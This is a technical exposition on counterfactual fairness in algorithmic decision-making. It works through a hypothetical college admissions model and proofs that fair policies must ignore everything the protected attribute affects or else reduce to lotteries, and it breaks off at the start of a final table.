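# Why counterfactual fairness forces a decision policy to ignore the protected attribute and everything it affects

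## What counterfactual fairness asks of a decision policy

A decision policy is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same decision had their race, gender or other protected attribute been different. Under fairly mild assumptions, such a policy can use only information that the protected attribute does not affect, and if the attribute affects everything the decision maker sees, the policy must give everyone the same chance.

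Counterfactual fairness comes from machine learning, where a model that learns from past decisions can pick up the prejudice in them. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the standard as a remedy in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved how tightly it restricts a decision policy in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. More recently, *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an extension of the 2017 definition to policies that make repeated decisions about the same person, and requires the standard to hold at every step.

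### A college that sees race and a test score

The example here is a hypothetical college from Nilforoshan and colleagues. Its admissions committee sees each applicant's race A, which is either a₀ or a₁, and standardized test score T. These are the applicant's covariates, X = (A, T), meaning everything the decision maker observes about a person, including the protected attribute.

Two other things matter that the committee does not see, the applicant's educational opportunities before college (E) and level of academic preparation (M). Race affects opportunities. Opportunities affect both preparation and the test score, and preparation affects the score as well. The causal graph draws each of these effects as an arrow:

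A → E, E → M, E → T, M → T

The committee's decision D then depends on A and T, and whether the applicant graduates depends on M and D. People disagree about what it means for race to cause anything. In this example, the arrow from race to schooling is an assumption.

A structural causal model replaces the arrows with equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and of a background term, which stands for whatever else influences it. The arrows never form a loop, so anyone who knew a person's background terms could solve the equations one after another and recover every other fact about that person. For the college, Nilforoshan and colleagues use these equations:

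- E = 1 + U_E for applicants in group a₀, and E = U_E for applicants in group a₁
- M = E + U_M
- T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + 7U_T

The background terms U_E, U_M and U_T are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Group a₁ starts one unit behind in opportunity, and the later equations carry this gap into preparation and scores.

The descendants of A are the variables that A affects, directly or through other variables. Following the arrows forward from A leads to E, M and T, so all three are descendants of race. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, count a variable among its own descendants. The same convention is useful here because it means "non-descendant" excludes race itself. If the application form also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, age would be a non-descendant.

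### Computing what would have happened

To work out what an applicant's score would have been with a different race, one needs the model's equations and a three-step procedure that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

1. Abduction: work out what the observed facts imply about the person's background terms.
2. Action: delete the equation for A and put the chosen value in its place.
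3. Prediction: solve the remaining equations again with the same background terms.

The results are the counterfactual covariates X(a′), the covariates the same person would have had if A had been a′. Race and its consequences change, while everything else about the person stays fixed.

Suppose two applicants from group a₁ both scored 50, and the committee cannot tell them apart. The first applicant's background terms are all zero. The second had unusually good schooling for the group (U_E = 1) and a bad day at the test (U_T = −9/7).

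| | First applicant, actual (a₁) | First applicant, had race been a₀ | Second applicant, actual (a₁) | Second applicant, had race been a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Preparation M | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Test score T | 50 | 59 | 50 | 61 |

In these equations, changing an applicant's race from a₁ to a₀ raises their score by 9 + E + M points, where E and M take the applicant's actual values. The committee sees neither E nor M, so abduction from race and score gives it a probability distribution over the background terms. Applicants with the same race and score can therefore have different counterfactual scores.

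In some models, abduction determines a person's noise term exactly. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax authority that screens for fraud, and assumes that income (on a scale from 0 to 1) equals 0.5, plus 0.2 for people born locally, plus one noise term. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9, so his noise term must be 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have had an income of exactly 0.7. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that a person's noise term is the same number in the actual and counterfactual worlds, as Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. A rival model in which the noise differs between the two worlds can match the data and the outcome of every possible experiment equally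 well, yet lead to a different conclusion about whether a given policy is counterfactually fair.

### The definition, in two forms

A policy d(x) gives the probability that a person with covariates x gets the positive decision. Under a strict cutoff, every probability is 0 or 1, and under a lottery, everyone has the same probability. To carry out a policy, the college can draw a number U_D uniformly between 0 and 1 for each applicant, independently of everything else, and admit the applicant (D = 1) if U_D is at most d(X). The counterfactual decision D(a′) uses the same draw with the counterfactual covariates, so it equals 1 if U_D is at most d(X(a′)).

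Kusner and colleagues state their definition for a predictor, the output of a model that forecasts some outcome. Written for a decision, it says that for a person with covariates x, whose actual attribute is a,

Pr(D(a) = y | X = x) = Pr(D(a′) = y | X = x)

for every possible decision y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. Nilforoshan and colleagues use an expectation instead:

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X] for every a′

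For a yes-or-no decision, the two equations are equivalent. Setting race to the value it already has changes nothing, so D(a) on the left of the first equation is the actual decision D. The expectation of a variable that is either 0 or 1 equals its probability of being 1, so the second equation is the first with y = 1. The case y = 0 follows because the two probabilities add up to 1. The equations are not equivalent for a prediction that can take many values, such as a first-year grade, because two different distributions can have the same average.

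In each group of applicants with the same race and the same score, the college must admit the same proportion as it would have admitted had their race been different.

One more rewriting brings the policy itself into view. Given a person's counterfactual covariates, the chance of a positive counterfactual decision is d(X(a′)), because U_D is independent of everything else. Averaging over the counterfactual covariates that are compatible with what the committee sees gives E[D(a′) | X] = E[d(X(a′)) | X]. The actual chance is d(X). So a policy is counterfactually fair exactly when

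E[d(X(a′)) | X] = d(X) for every a′

Under the averaging equation, the college must admit an a₁ applicant who scored 50 with a probability equal to a weighted average of its admission probabilities for a₀ applicants at each score. The weight on each score is the probability that this applicant would have gotten it as a member of a₀.

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with that same person's counterfactual, not with a real applicant of a different race who has the same score. Kusner and colleagues stress that the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose scores followed X = A + U, where A is a number and U is a background term, and the decision depended on U alone. Changing A would change nobody's decision, so the policy would satisfy counterfactual fairness. Yet two people with the same X but different values of A must have different values of U, so the policy could well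 treat them differently.

The definition does not specify which attributes deserve protection. Silva calls that choice a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. The definition also does not require the decisions to be good. In Silva's example, a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair, however badly it predicts.

### Why deleting the race column is not enough

An older and simpler idea is to keep the protected attribute out of the policy's inputs. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) calls this blinding, and Kusner and colleagues call it fairness through unawareness. Formally, the value of d must not change when A changes and every other covariate stays the same.

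Suppose the college admits everyone with a score of at least 55 and never looks at race. This policy is blind, but race still affects its decisions through schooling and the score. The two applicants in the table each scored 50 and are rejected. Had their race been a₀, they would have scored 59 and 61 and been admitted. For applicants from a₁ with a score of 50, the right side of the averaging equation is 0 and the left side is above 0, so the policy is not counterfactually fair.

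Blinding can even introduce unfairness that a policy with access to race would avoid. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving, U, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars. Members of one race buy red cars more often for other reasons, and are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. In the linear version, the preference for red is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, with none of the coefficients zero. An insurer that fits a regression of Y on X alone gets a prediction proportional to X. Since X moves with race, so does the prediction, although race has nothing to do with accidents. A regression on both X and A gives

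(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The race term cancels exactly the part of X that race produced, leaving only aggressive driving, which race does not affect. The prediction that uses race is therefore counterfactually fair, while the one that omits it is not.

Some recent work still tests for counterfactual fairness by flipping A in a person's record and leaving the other entries as they are. *CAFP* (2026), which presents a method for correcting a model's predictions after training, uses such a check. It acknowledges that the check drops the causal meaning of the background terms and assumes that any unfair influence of A shows up directly in the prediction. The test is reasonable under that assumption, but it would find nothing wrong with the college's cutoff of 55, because flipping A would leave the score unchanged.

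### One way to satisfy the definition

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of A. Likewise, a policy d is counterfactually fair if d(X) = g(W) for some function g, where W consists of covariates that A does not affect.

The proof follows the three steps. Abduction settles what is known about the background terms. Action replaces the equation for A. In the prediction step, consider how the model computes W. The equation for W does not contain A, since otherwise A would be a direct cause of W. It does not contain any descendant of A either, since W would then be a descendant as well. The same goes for the causes of W, and for their causes, all the way back. The replacement therefore touches no equation that W depends on, and W(a′) = W whatever the background terms are. It follows that d(X(a′)) = g(W(a′)) = g(W) = d(X).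 The two sides of the averaging equation agree for each person separately, before any averaging. ∎

The college sees only race and a score that race affects, so W is empty and g is a constant. The lemma therefore guarantees counterfactual fairness only for lotteries that give every applicant the same chance of admission. If the form also asked for age, the college could admit by age. Kusner and colleagues wrote that many problems will have few, if any, observed variables that protected demographic traits do not affect. In their own test case, predicting first-year grades in law school, they had no such variable to use because they believed that race and sex biased both the entrance exam and earlier grades.

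By the lemma, ignoring everything that race affects is sufficient for counterfactual fairness, but a college that wants to use test scores also needs to know whether it is necessary. It is not always necessary, since the insurer's fair prediction is built from race and a variable that race affects. Kusner and colleagues allowed for such cases but thought them special. They wrote that a predictor may use a descendant of A only if the predictor's overall dependence on A disappears, "which will not happen in general", but they did not prove this. Nilforoshan and colleagues later proved a version of the claim for covariates with finitely many values, on the condition that counterfactual covariates vary enough from person to person. Fawkes and Evans found that when all variables are discrete, almost every causal model rules out exceptions. We still have to determine exactly which conditions prevent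 a cancellation like the insurer's, and whether the people who apply to real colleges, lenders and employers meet them.

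## From equal on average to equal almost surely

The averaging equation, E[d(X(a′)) | X] = d(X), sets a person's chance of a positive decision equal to the average chance over the covariates this person might have had in another group. Suppose the college gives an applicant a 50% chance. The equation holds if the applicant would have had a 50% chance with any of those covariates. It also holds if those covariates were equally likely to guarantee admission or rejection, even though a change of race would then move the applicant's chance from 50% to either 0% or 100%.

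The stronger property is that d(X(a′)) = d(X) almost surely, meaning that with probability 1 a person has the same chance of a positive decision in both worlds. This property implies the averaging equation. The converse holds for every yes-or-no policy, and it holds for randomized policies if nothing influences both race and the other covariates.

### Yes-or-no policies

A deterministic policy sets every d(x) to 0 or 1. If the college rejects everyone with covariates x, the average of d(X(a′)) for these applicants must be 0. Since d is never negative, nothing could offset a positive value, so d(X(a′)) is 0 almost surely for them. If the college admits everyone with covariates x, the average must be 1, and since d never exceeds 1, d(X(a′)) is 1 almost surely by the same reasoning. So d(X(a′)) = d(X) almost surely under any causal model.

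Fawkes and Evans prove a more general version. They call a variable almost surely invariant if each person's value stays the same when an intervention changes A. They call it distributionally invariant, given some other variables, if its probability distribution stays the same among people who share those variables and the same actual A. Their proof includes an example of a variable that is distributionally invariant but not almost surely invariant. One fair coin sets A to 0 or 1, a second does the same for U, and the outcome is 1 when the coins differ and 0 otherwise. Setting A to 0 makes the outcome U, and setting A to 1 makes it 1 − U. Both are fair coin flips, so changing A doesn't change the outcome's distribution, but it does change every person's outcome.

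The two definitions are equivalent when the outcome is among the variables held fixed. The outcome then has only one possible value in the actual world, so the counterfactual distribution matches only if it puts all its probability on that value. Fixing X also fixes any prediction f(X), so Fawkes and Evans conclude that the definition by Kusner and colleagues, which compares distributions given X, is equivalent to a later definition by Veitch and colleagues, which requires almost-sure equality. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) reaches the same result by pairing each person's actual covariates with their counterfactual ones. A deterministic predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it gives the same output for both members of almost every pair.

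The equivalence does not extend to randomized policies, because X does not determine the decision, which also depends on the random draw U_D. X does determine the chance d(X), but applying the argument to d(X) as the outcome would require d(X(a′)) to have the same distribution as d(X) given X, and the averaging equation guarantees only the same mean.

### A short derivation for randomized policies

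Equal averages are enough when there is no confounding. To show this, suppose there are two groups, a₀ and a₁, and A is independent of the pair (X(a₀), X(a₁)). Let F₀ = d(X(a₀)) be a person's chance as a member of a₀, and let F₁ = d(X(a₁)) be the same person's chance as a member of a₁.

1. For people who are actually in a₀, X equals X(a₀), so the averaging equation becomes E[F₁ | X(a₀), A = a₀] = F₀. Without confounding, people with the same X(a₀) have the same distribution of X(a₁) whichever group they are in. The condition A = a₀ therefore makes no difference, and E[F₁ | X(a₀)] = F₀ for the whole population.
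2. Starting from people in a₁ gives E[F₀ | X(a₁)] = F₁ in the same way.
3. Multiply the first equation by F₀ and average over everyone, which gives E[F₀F₁] = E[F₀²]. Multiplying the second by F₁ gives E[F₀F₁] = E[F₁²].
4. Expand the square:

E[(F₁ − F₀)²] = E[F₁²] − 2E[F₀F₁] + E[F₀²] = 0

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if F₁ = F₀ almost surely. One of the two is the person's actual chance, and therefore d(X(a′)) = d(X) almost surely. ∎

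The derivation needs the averaging equation in both directions. With the first equation alone, the expected squared difference would be E[F₁²] − E[F₀²], which can be positive. Averaging smooths out variation, so F₀, an average of F₁, cannot vary more across the population than F₁. But F₁ is also an average of F₀, so the two must vary equally, which is possible only if the averaging removes no variation. With more than two groups, the same argument works for each pair.

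### From equal chances to a lottery

Two applicants can have different chances of admission even if each has the same chance in both worlds. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which a coin flip sets X to 0 or 1, and setting A to 1 adds 2 to X. A therefore never changes whether X is even. A policy that admits everyone with an even X is counterfactually fair, although A affects X and the policy is not a lottery.

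In that example, a person with X = 0 can only have the counterfactual value 2, but a person's actual test score rarely determines their counterfactual score. Suppose the covariates are race and a test score, and let T(a₀) and T(a₁) be the scores a person would have in the two groups. Assume the pair has a joint density that is positive everywhere, so every combination of scores is possible. Let d₀(s) be the chance that the policy accepts an a₀ applicant with score s, and d₁(t) the chance that it accepts an a₁ applicant with score t.

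The previous derivation gives d₀(T(a₀)) = d₁(T(a₁)) almost surely. The pairs (s, t) for which d₀(s) and d₁(t) differ therefore form a set with probability zero. Because the density is positive everywhere, this set must have zero area in the plane. Fubini's theorem says that one can compute an area by adding up the lengths of its slices, so for almost every s, the slice of this set at s has length zero. Choose one such score, s*. Then d₁(t) = d₀(s*) for almost every t, which means that nearly all a₁ applicants have the same chance, p. Since d₀(T(a₀)) equals d₁(T(a₁)) almost surely, the a₀ applicants have chance p as well. The policy is a lottery, except perhaps at scores that occur with probability zero. ∎

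If the application also includes age, and race does not affect age, the argument applies separately at each age. The chance may then vary with age but not with race or score.

The college example from Nilforoshan and colleagues meets both assumptions. In its equations, race is independent of the other background terms, so there is no confounding. The gap between an applicant's two scores is 9 + E + M, with E and M as they would be under a₁. This gap is normally distributed, so it can be any number. For any given gap, the test-day term 7U_T can still move T(a₁) to any value. Every pair of scores therefore has positive density, and the college's only counterfactually fair policies are lotteries.

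### When race and scores share a cause

With confounding, a randomized policy can satisfy the averaging equation and still give some people different chances in the two worlds.

Imagine a college that admits every applicant with a high score, half of those with a middle score, and none with a low score. All the applicants with middle scores come from one town, where everyone belongs to group a₁. The town's school puts all a₁ pupils in one standard program, which leads to a middle score. It would flip a coin to place an a₀ pupil in either a strong class, which leads to a high score, or a weak class, which leads to a low score. Applicants from elsewhere include members of both groups, and their scores do not depend on race.

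| Actual covariates | Covariates had race been different | Actual chance | Counterfactual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, high | a₁, high | 1 | 1 |
| a₀, low | a₁, low | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, high | a₀, high | 1 | 1 |
| a₁, low | a₀, low | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, middle | a₀, high or low with equal probability | 1/2 | 1 or 0, on average 1/2 |

The averaging equation holds in every row, so the policy is counterfactually fair. Yet every applicant from the town would have had a different chance as a member of group a₀, with a squared difference of 1/4.

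The derivation fails at its first step. Among actual a₀ applicants with high scores, F₁ is always 1. But the people who would have high scores as members of a₀ also include half of the town's applicants, for whom F₁ is 1/2. The town influences both race and scores, so conditioning on A = a₀ now changes the distribution of F₁ among these people.

The college could not exploit this with a strict yes-or-no policy. It would have to treat the town's applicants like both the high scorers and the low scorers, so it would have to admit everyone or no one.

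For covariates with finitely many values, Nilforoshan and colleagues describe such policies with a random walk. The walk starts at some covariates x. Each step picks a value a′ of the attribute at random, draws the counterfactual covariates X(a′) for a person with the current covariates, and moves there. Once the walk enters certain sets of covariates, called recurrent classes, it never leaves and keeps returning to every member of the set. Every counterfactually fair policy gives the same chance to everyone within a recurrent class. People outside these classes get an average of the classes' chances, weighted by the probability that a walk starting from their covariates ends up in each class.

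In the example, the high scorers of both races form one recurrent class and the low scorers form another. A walk that starts from a middle score ends up in each class with probability 1/2, which gives the town's applicants their chance of 1/2.

Without confounding, every covariate value that actually occurs belongs to a recurrent class. If the starting race is chosen with equal probability and the starting covariates are drawn from people of that race, one step of the walk leaves the distribution of covariates unchanged. The walk therefore cannot leave any of these values for good, because the probability of that value would then shrink over time. A person's actual and counterfactual covariates then lie in the same class and have the same chance, which confirms the squared-difference result for finite data.

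The town example also requires that a high scorer from elsewhere could never have had a low score. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that if everyone could have had any of the covariate values found in the other group, and there are finitely many such values, a counterfactually fair policy must be a lottery, even with confounding.

### Why infinitely many scores are harder

With finitely many covariate values, the lottery theorem has a short proof. Take a person with the highest chance of admission. By the averaging equation, that chance equals an average over all the covariate values in the other group, which is possible only if every chance in the average is equally high. Applying the same reasoning to someone in the other group shows that everyone in the first group has this chance too. When there are infinitely many possible scores, there may be no highest chance.

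Suppose that scores can be any whole number n, positive or negative, and that the college admits applicants of either race with probability 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ). The chance is 1/3 at a score of −1, 1/2 at 0 and 2/3 at 1, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. For each applicant, some scores carry a higher chance and others a lower one, so there is a distribution of counterfactual scores that gives every whole number a positive probability and whose average chance equals the applicant's own. If confounding is allowed, the counterfactual scores can follow these distributions. The policy is then counterfactually fair even though it favors higher scores and any applicant's score could have been any other whole number had their race been different.

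Proposition F.8 of Nilforoshan and colleagues rules out such cases without assuming that there is no confounding. It covers policies for which no useful covariate is unaffected by A, and it concludes that they are lotteries if two conditions hold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues later restate it with the same proof. Written for counterfactual fairness, the conditions are:

1. For every group a and every set S of covariates with Pr(X ∈ S | A = a) > 0, almost surely Pr(X(a) ∈ S or A = a | X) > 0.
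2. For every group a and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that for every set S with Pr(X ∈ S | A = a) < δ, almost surely Pr(X(a) ∈ S, A ≠ a | X) < ε.

The first condition is a continuous version of positivity, which requires that people in one group have some chance of having any covariates found in the other. If some fraction of a group has covariates in S, almost everyone outside the group must have some chance of having counterfactual covariates in S. This rules out the town example, where a high scorer from a₀ could not have had a low score as a member of a₁. It also rules out a model in which changing race adds a fixed number of points to everyone's score.

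The second condition works in the opposite direction. If few members of a group have covariates in S, then almost nobody outside the group can have a large chance of their counterfactual covariates falling in S. The same δ must work for everyone. This excludes the whole-number example, because the best applicants' counterfactual scores are mostly extremely rare ones.

The second condition also excludes policies that favor one race but satisfy the averaging equation by treating a few rare scores differently. Suppose that actual scores vary continuously, so that almost no one scores exactly 60 or exactly 70. Half of the time, an a₁ applicant would have scored exactly 60 as a member of a₀, and an a₀ applicant would have scored exactly 70 as a member of a₁. The rest of the time, their counterfactual scores are distributed like the actual scores in the other group. The college could then give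 a₁ applicants a 50% chance and a₀ applicants a 40% chance, with two exceptions: 60% for an a₀ applicant who scores exactly 60, and 30% for an a₁ applicant who scores exactly 70. The averaging equation holds for almost everyone, because half of 60% plus half of 40% is 50%, and half of 30% plus half of 50% is 40%. The second condition fails because a score of exactly 60 has probability zero among actual a₀ applicants but probability 1/2 among the counterfactual scores of a₁ applicants.

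### The proof of Proposition F.8

The proof replaces the highest chance with d_max, the essential supremum of d, which is the smallest number that d(X) exceeds with probability zero. By the second condition, counterfactual chances also exceed d_max with probability zero.

**Some group reaches d_max with positive probability.** Suppose instead that d(X) = d_max has probability zero in every group. There are finitely many groups, so at least one of them, a₀, must have members with chances as close to d_max as we like. Let a₁ be another group. By the averaging equation, the expected shortfall of a person's counterfactual chance is the same as the person's actual shortfall:

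E[d_max − d(X(a₁)) | X] = d_max − d(X)

Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity with mean m is at least ρ with probability at most m/ρ. It follows that

Pr(d_max − d(X(a₁)) < ρ | X) ≥ 1 − (d_max − d(X))/ρ

For members of a₀ whose own chance is within ρ/2 of d_max, the right side is above 1/2, so their counterfactual chance is within ρ of d_max more than half the time.

As ρ shrinks, the share of a₁ with a chance within ρ of d_max goes to zero, because almost no one in a₁ has a chance of exactly d_max. Once this share is small enough, the second condition, with ε = 1/2, implies that people outside a₁ have counterfactual covariates whose chance is in this range less than half of the time. This contradicts the previous paragraph.

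**Almost everyone in any other group must then have chance d_max.** Let a₀ now be a group in which a positive fraction has chance d_max, and let a₁ be any other group. Suppose a positive fraction of a₁ had a lower chance. By the first condition, almost every member of a₀ would have some probability of a counterfactual in that part of a₁. For the members of a₀ with chance d_max, the average counterfactual chance would then be below d_max, which contradicts the averaging equation. So almost everyone in a₁ has chance d_max.

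**Everyone else follows.** The covariates in a₁ with any other chance form a set with probability zero. By the second condition, people outside a₁ almost never have counterfactual covariates in this set. Their average counterfactual chance is d_max, so their actual chance is d_max too. The policy is a lottery. ∎

### A test with normal scores

The proof needs the second condition to hold with the same δ for everyone, including people with extreme scores. Ordinary models of test scores often fail this requirement.

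Suppose that T(a₀) and T(a₁) are jointly normal with means 0 and −0.5, variances of 1, and correlation r, where 0 < r < 1, and that race is independent of the pair. For an a₀ applicant with score t, the counterfactual score as a member of a₁ is normal with mean −0.5 + rt and variance 1 − r². This distribution gives every interval positive probability, so the first condition holds.

To test the second condition, let S be the set of scores above c. An a₀ applicant who scores (c + 0.5)/r has a counterfactual score above c exactly half of the time, and applicants with higher scores do so more often. With r = 0.8 and c = 3, only about 1 in 4,300 members of a₁ score above 3, yet an a₀ applicant with a score of 5 would have had about an 80% chance of scoring above 3 as a member of a₁. Raising c makes S as rare as we like, but there are always a few a₀ applicants with scores so high that their counterfactual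 scores fall in S more than half of the time. So no δ works for ε = 1/2, and the second condition fails for every r strictly between 0 and 1.

The squared-difference argument still applies because there is no confounding and, with r below 1, the joint density of the two scores is positive everywhere. Every counterfactually fair policy is therefore a lottery. The same conclusion follows from a standard result about jointly normal variables, that no function of one score can have a correlation above r with a function of the other. F₀ and F₁ are equal, so if they varied at all, their correlation would be 1.

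The college in the running example has the same problem with extreme scores. The gap between an applicant's two scores is almost always small compared with an enormous score, so an applicant with an enormous score would almost certainly have had one in the other group as well. The second condition therefore fails, so Proposition F.8 does not cover the college's equations as Nilforoshan and colleagues wrote them. Their finite theorem does not cover continuous scores either, but the squared-difference argument shows that their conclusion about the college is correct.

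The difficulty disappears on a test with a lowest and a highest possible score if, for everyone outside a group, the density of the counterfactual score is at most a constant K times the density of actual scores in that group. Setting δ = ε/K then satisfies the second condition. Normal distributions cut off at both ends meet this density bound.

Even if the correlation is very close to 1, a counterfactually fair college cannot use scores. Since a₁ applicants score half a point lower on average, the college could try to offset the gap by admitting a₀ applicants with a score of at least 1 and a₁ applicants with a score of at least 0.5. With r = 0.99, an a₀ applicant who scores 1.1 is certain to be admitted. If the same applicant had been a member of a₁, their score would have had mean 0.589 and standard deviation 0.141, and would have reached the 0.5 cutoff only about 74% of the time, so the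 averaging equation fails. These two cutoffs are counterfactually fair only if r is exactly 1, so that changing race moves every score by exactly half a point.

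## How mild the assumptions are

The theorem's importance depends on how seriously one should take exact cases, such as a correlation of exactly 1 between an applicant's two possible scores.

Nilforoshan and colleagues call their conditions "relatively mild". When the covariates have finitely many values, the main condition is positivity among people with the same values of the variables that race does not affect. They argue that race presumably affects scores in complex ways that differ from person to person, so among applicants with a given score, some would have had each of the other scores had their race been different. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that one would expect this if individual effects came from a suitably rounded normal distribution.

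Fawkes and Evans argue more abstractly, without relying on facts about race or schools. They prove that exceptions make up a vanishing part of the space of all discrete causal models.

### Measuring the space of causal models

Proposition 4.6 of Fawkes and Evans concerns functions f that satisfy f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) almost surely, such as a yes-or-no policy whose decision never changes when race changes. If all variables are discrete, then for almost all structural causal models, only functions of the non-descendants of A have this property.

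"Almost all" only has a meaning if we can measure sets of models. Suppose the college's test has three possible results: low, middle and high. An applicant's background may be complicated, but all that matters for the test is which result it would produce in group a₀ and which in group a₁. There are nine such pairs of results, and each is a response function, a rule that assigns a result to each group. The noise term only picks one of the nine rules, so a causal model of the test amounts to nine probabilities that add up to 1.

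The set of all such lists of probabilities is called the probability simplex. With three probabilities it is a triangle, and with nine it is the eight-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. "Almost all models" means all models except a set with Lebesgue measure zero.

A larger graph needs a simplex for each variable. If the result depended on race and on whether an applicant's schooling was good or bad, each response function would assign one of three results to each of the four combinations, so there would be 3⁴ = 81 response functions.

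The proof starts with a function f that depends on at least one descendant of A (which may be A itself).

1. **The probability that a change of race changes f is a polynomial.** A choice of one response function for every variable settles what happens under each race. Since the noise terms are independent, the probability of such a choice is a product of entries from the separate lists. Adding up these products over all the choices for which f(X(a)) and f(X(a′)) differ gives a polynomial in the entries. The function f is invariant exactly where this polynomial is zero for every pair of races.
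2. **For some pair of races, the polynomial is not zero everywhere.** It is enough to find one model in which f changes. List the variables so that causes come before effects, and let D be the earliest descendant of A that f depends on. For some values of the other covariates, changing D from d to d′ changes f. Now choose a model in which the difference between two races travels along a causal path from A to D, so that D is d under one race and d′ under the other. Let every other covariate that f depends on keep its value whatever happens. Covariates along the path may change, but they come before D, so f does not depend on them. The change of race therefore changes f.
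3. **A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.** A polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. A polynomial in x and y becomes a polynomial in x alone once y has a fixed value, and for all but finitely many values of y it still has a nonzero coefficient. Almost every slice of the zero set therefore has length zero, and by Fubini's theorem the whole set has area zero. The same step works for each further variable.
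4. **There are finitely many functions to check.** Two races and three results make six possible covariate values, and so 2⁶ = 64 yes-or-no policies. Each policy that depends on a descendant is invariant only on a set of measure zero, and a union of at most 64 such sets also has measure zero. ∎

This version repairs two details of the published proof. Fawkes and Evans let D be any descendant that f uses and hold all other covariates fixed, which may be impossible if race affects D only through one of those covariates. They also measure volume in a single simplex for the joint distribution of all the noise terms, although they assume the noise terms are independent. When there are several noise terms, the independent distributions have zero volume in that simplex, so a claim about almost all joint distributions could be false for every independent one. This version avoids the problem by using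 a separate simplex for each variable.

### Randomized policies

Step 4 does not work as it stands for policies that can assign any probability between 0 and 1. There are uncountably many such policies, and a union of uncountably many sets of measure zero can fill the whole space.

But whether d(X(a)) equals d(X(a′)) depends only on which covariate values have the same chance. A policy that gives two groups of people chances of 20% and 70% satisfies the equality exactly when one that gives them 30% and 40% does. So it is enough to consider the ways of partitioning the covariate values into groups. Six values can be partitioned in 203 ways. Steps 1 to 3 apply to each partition, and a union of 203 sets of measure zero still has measure zero. Without confounding, the averaging equation implies that people almost surely have the same chance in both worlds, so for almost all discrete models, every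 counterfactually fair policy is a function of the non-descendants.

The form of the polynomial gives a stronger result. Every term is a product of probabilities with a plus sign, so the terms cannot cancel, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. An exception therefore requires some response functions to have a probability of exactly zero, which means that certain reactions to race must be impossible in the model.

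It usually has to rule out many of them. Let d₀(s) again be the chance for an a₀ applicant with result s, and d₁(t) the chance for an a₁ applicant with result t. Without confounding, d₀(s) must equal d₁(t) whenever some applicants would have result s in a₀ and t in a₁. Suppose that belonging to a₁ never helps anyone and costs an applicant either nothing or one level, and that both happen wherever they can. Positivity then fails, because no high scorer from a₀ would have had a low result in a₁. Still, the remaining five response functions connect all the chances:

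d₀(low) = d₁(low) = d₀(middle) = d₁(middle) = d₀(high) = d₁(high)

The policy is a lottery, even though four of the nine response functions have probability zero. The same chain works for a test with scores from 0 to 100. If, at each score above 0, membership in a₁ would lower the scores of 1% of a₀ applicants by one point and leave the other 99% unchanged, the college can still use only lotteries. Positivity is therefore a stronger condition than the conclusion requires.

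### Models that allow more than lotteries

A counterfactually fair policy can treat some applicants better than others only if the covariate values fall into separate classes, where changing an applicant's race never moves the applicant from one class to another.

The simplest way for this to happen is a constant shift, where T(a₀) = T(a₁) + c for every applicant. An a₀ applicant with score s would have scored s − c in a₁. If the cutoff for a₀ is c points higher than the cutoff for a₁, this applicant passes both cutoffs or neither. Nilforoshan and colleagues note this exception and think it is unlikely in practice.

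At the paper's example college, the conclusion that only lotteries are fair depends on a single term in the equation for the score, the product of opportunities and preparation, E × M. Without that term, moving from a₁ to a₀ would add exactly 8 points to everyone's score, and cutoffs of 60 for a₀ and 52 for a₁ would be counterfactually fair.

A constant shift is a special case of rank preservation. Under rank preservation, an applicant at the 90th percentile of group a₀ would have been at the 90th percentile of group a₁ had they belonged to that group. The same holds for every other percentile, although the difference in points may vary between percentiles. If scores are continuous and there is no confounding, the college can make counterfactually fair decisions using an applicant's percentile within their own group, for example by admitting the top tenth of each group.

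The form of a model's equations often implies rank preservation. De Lara (2025) points out in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* that additive noise implies it. If the score equals a number that depends on race plus a noise term, the person with the highest noise term would rank first in either group.

Hidden variables can undo this. Each equation for the college's applicants has additive noise, but the committee sees only race and the final score. If it also saw E and M, it could solve the equations for each applicant's background terms. For an a₁ applicant, U_E = E, U_M = M − E, and U_T follows from the score. Race affects none of these terms, so any policy based on them would be counterfactually fair. Several algorithms that use affected covariates rely on this idea. The same causal model can therefore allow many fair policies when the committee has full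 records, but only lotteries when it sees just race and the score.

The parity example from Fawkes and Evans is another exception. In it, the attribute adds 2 to a number, so it never changes whether the number is even. The number can take four values, which makes 16 response functions, and the model gives all the probability to two of them. If the attribute added 1 instead of 2 for a few people at each starting value, it could change whether the number is even, and only lotteries would be counterfactually fair. Fawkes and Evans use the example to show that such exceptions need not appear in the causal graph. The graph has arrows from the attribute to the number and from the number to the outcome, yet the attribute has no effect on the outcome.

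### What data can settle

Nobody sees the same applicant's score under two races. Records can show how scores are distributed in each group, but not what score an applicant in one group would have had in the other.

In the earlier example, where scores were normal with means 0 in a₀ and −0.5 in a₁, the correlation r between an applicant's two scores determines which policies are fair but does not affect the distribution of race and actual scores.

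| Correlation r | What an a₀ applicant who scored 1 would have scored in a₁ | Counterfactually fair policies |
|---|---|---|
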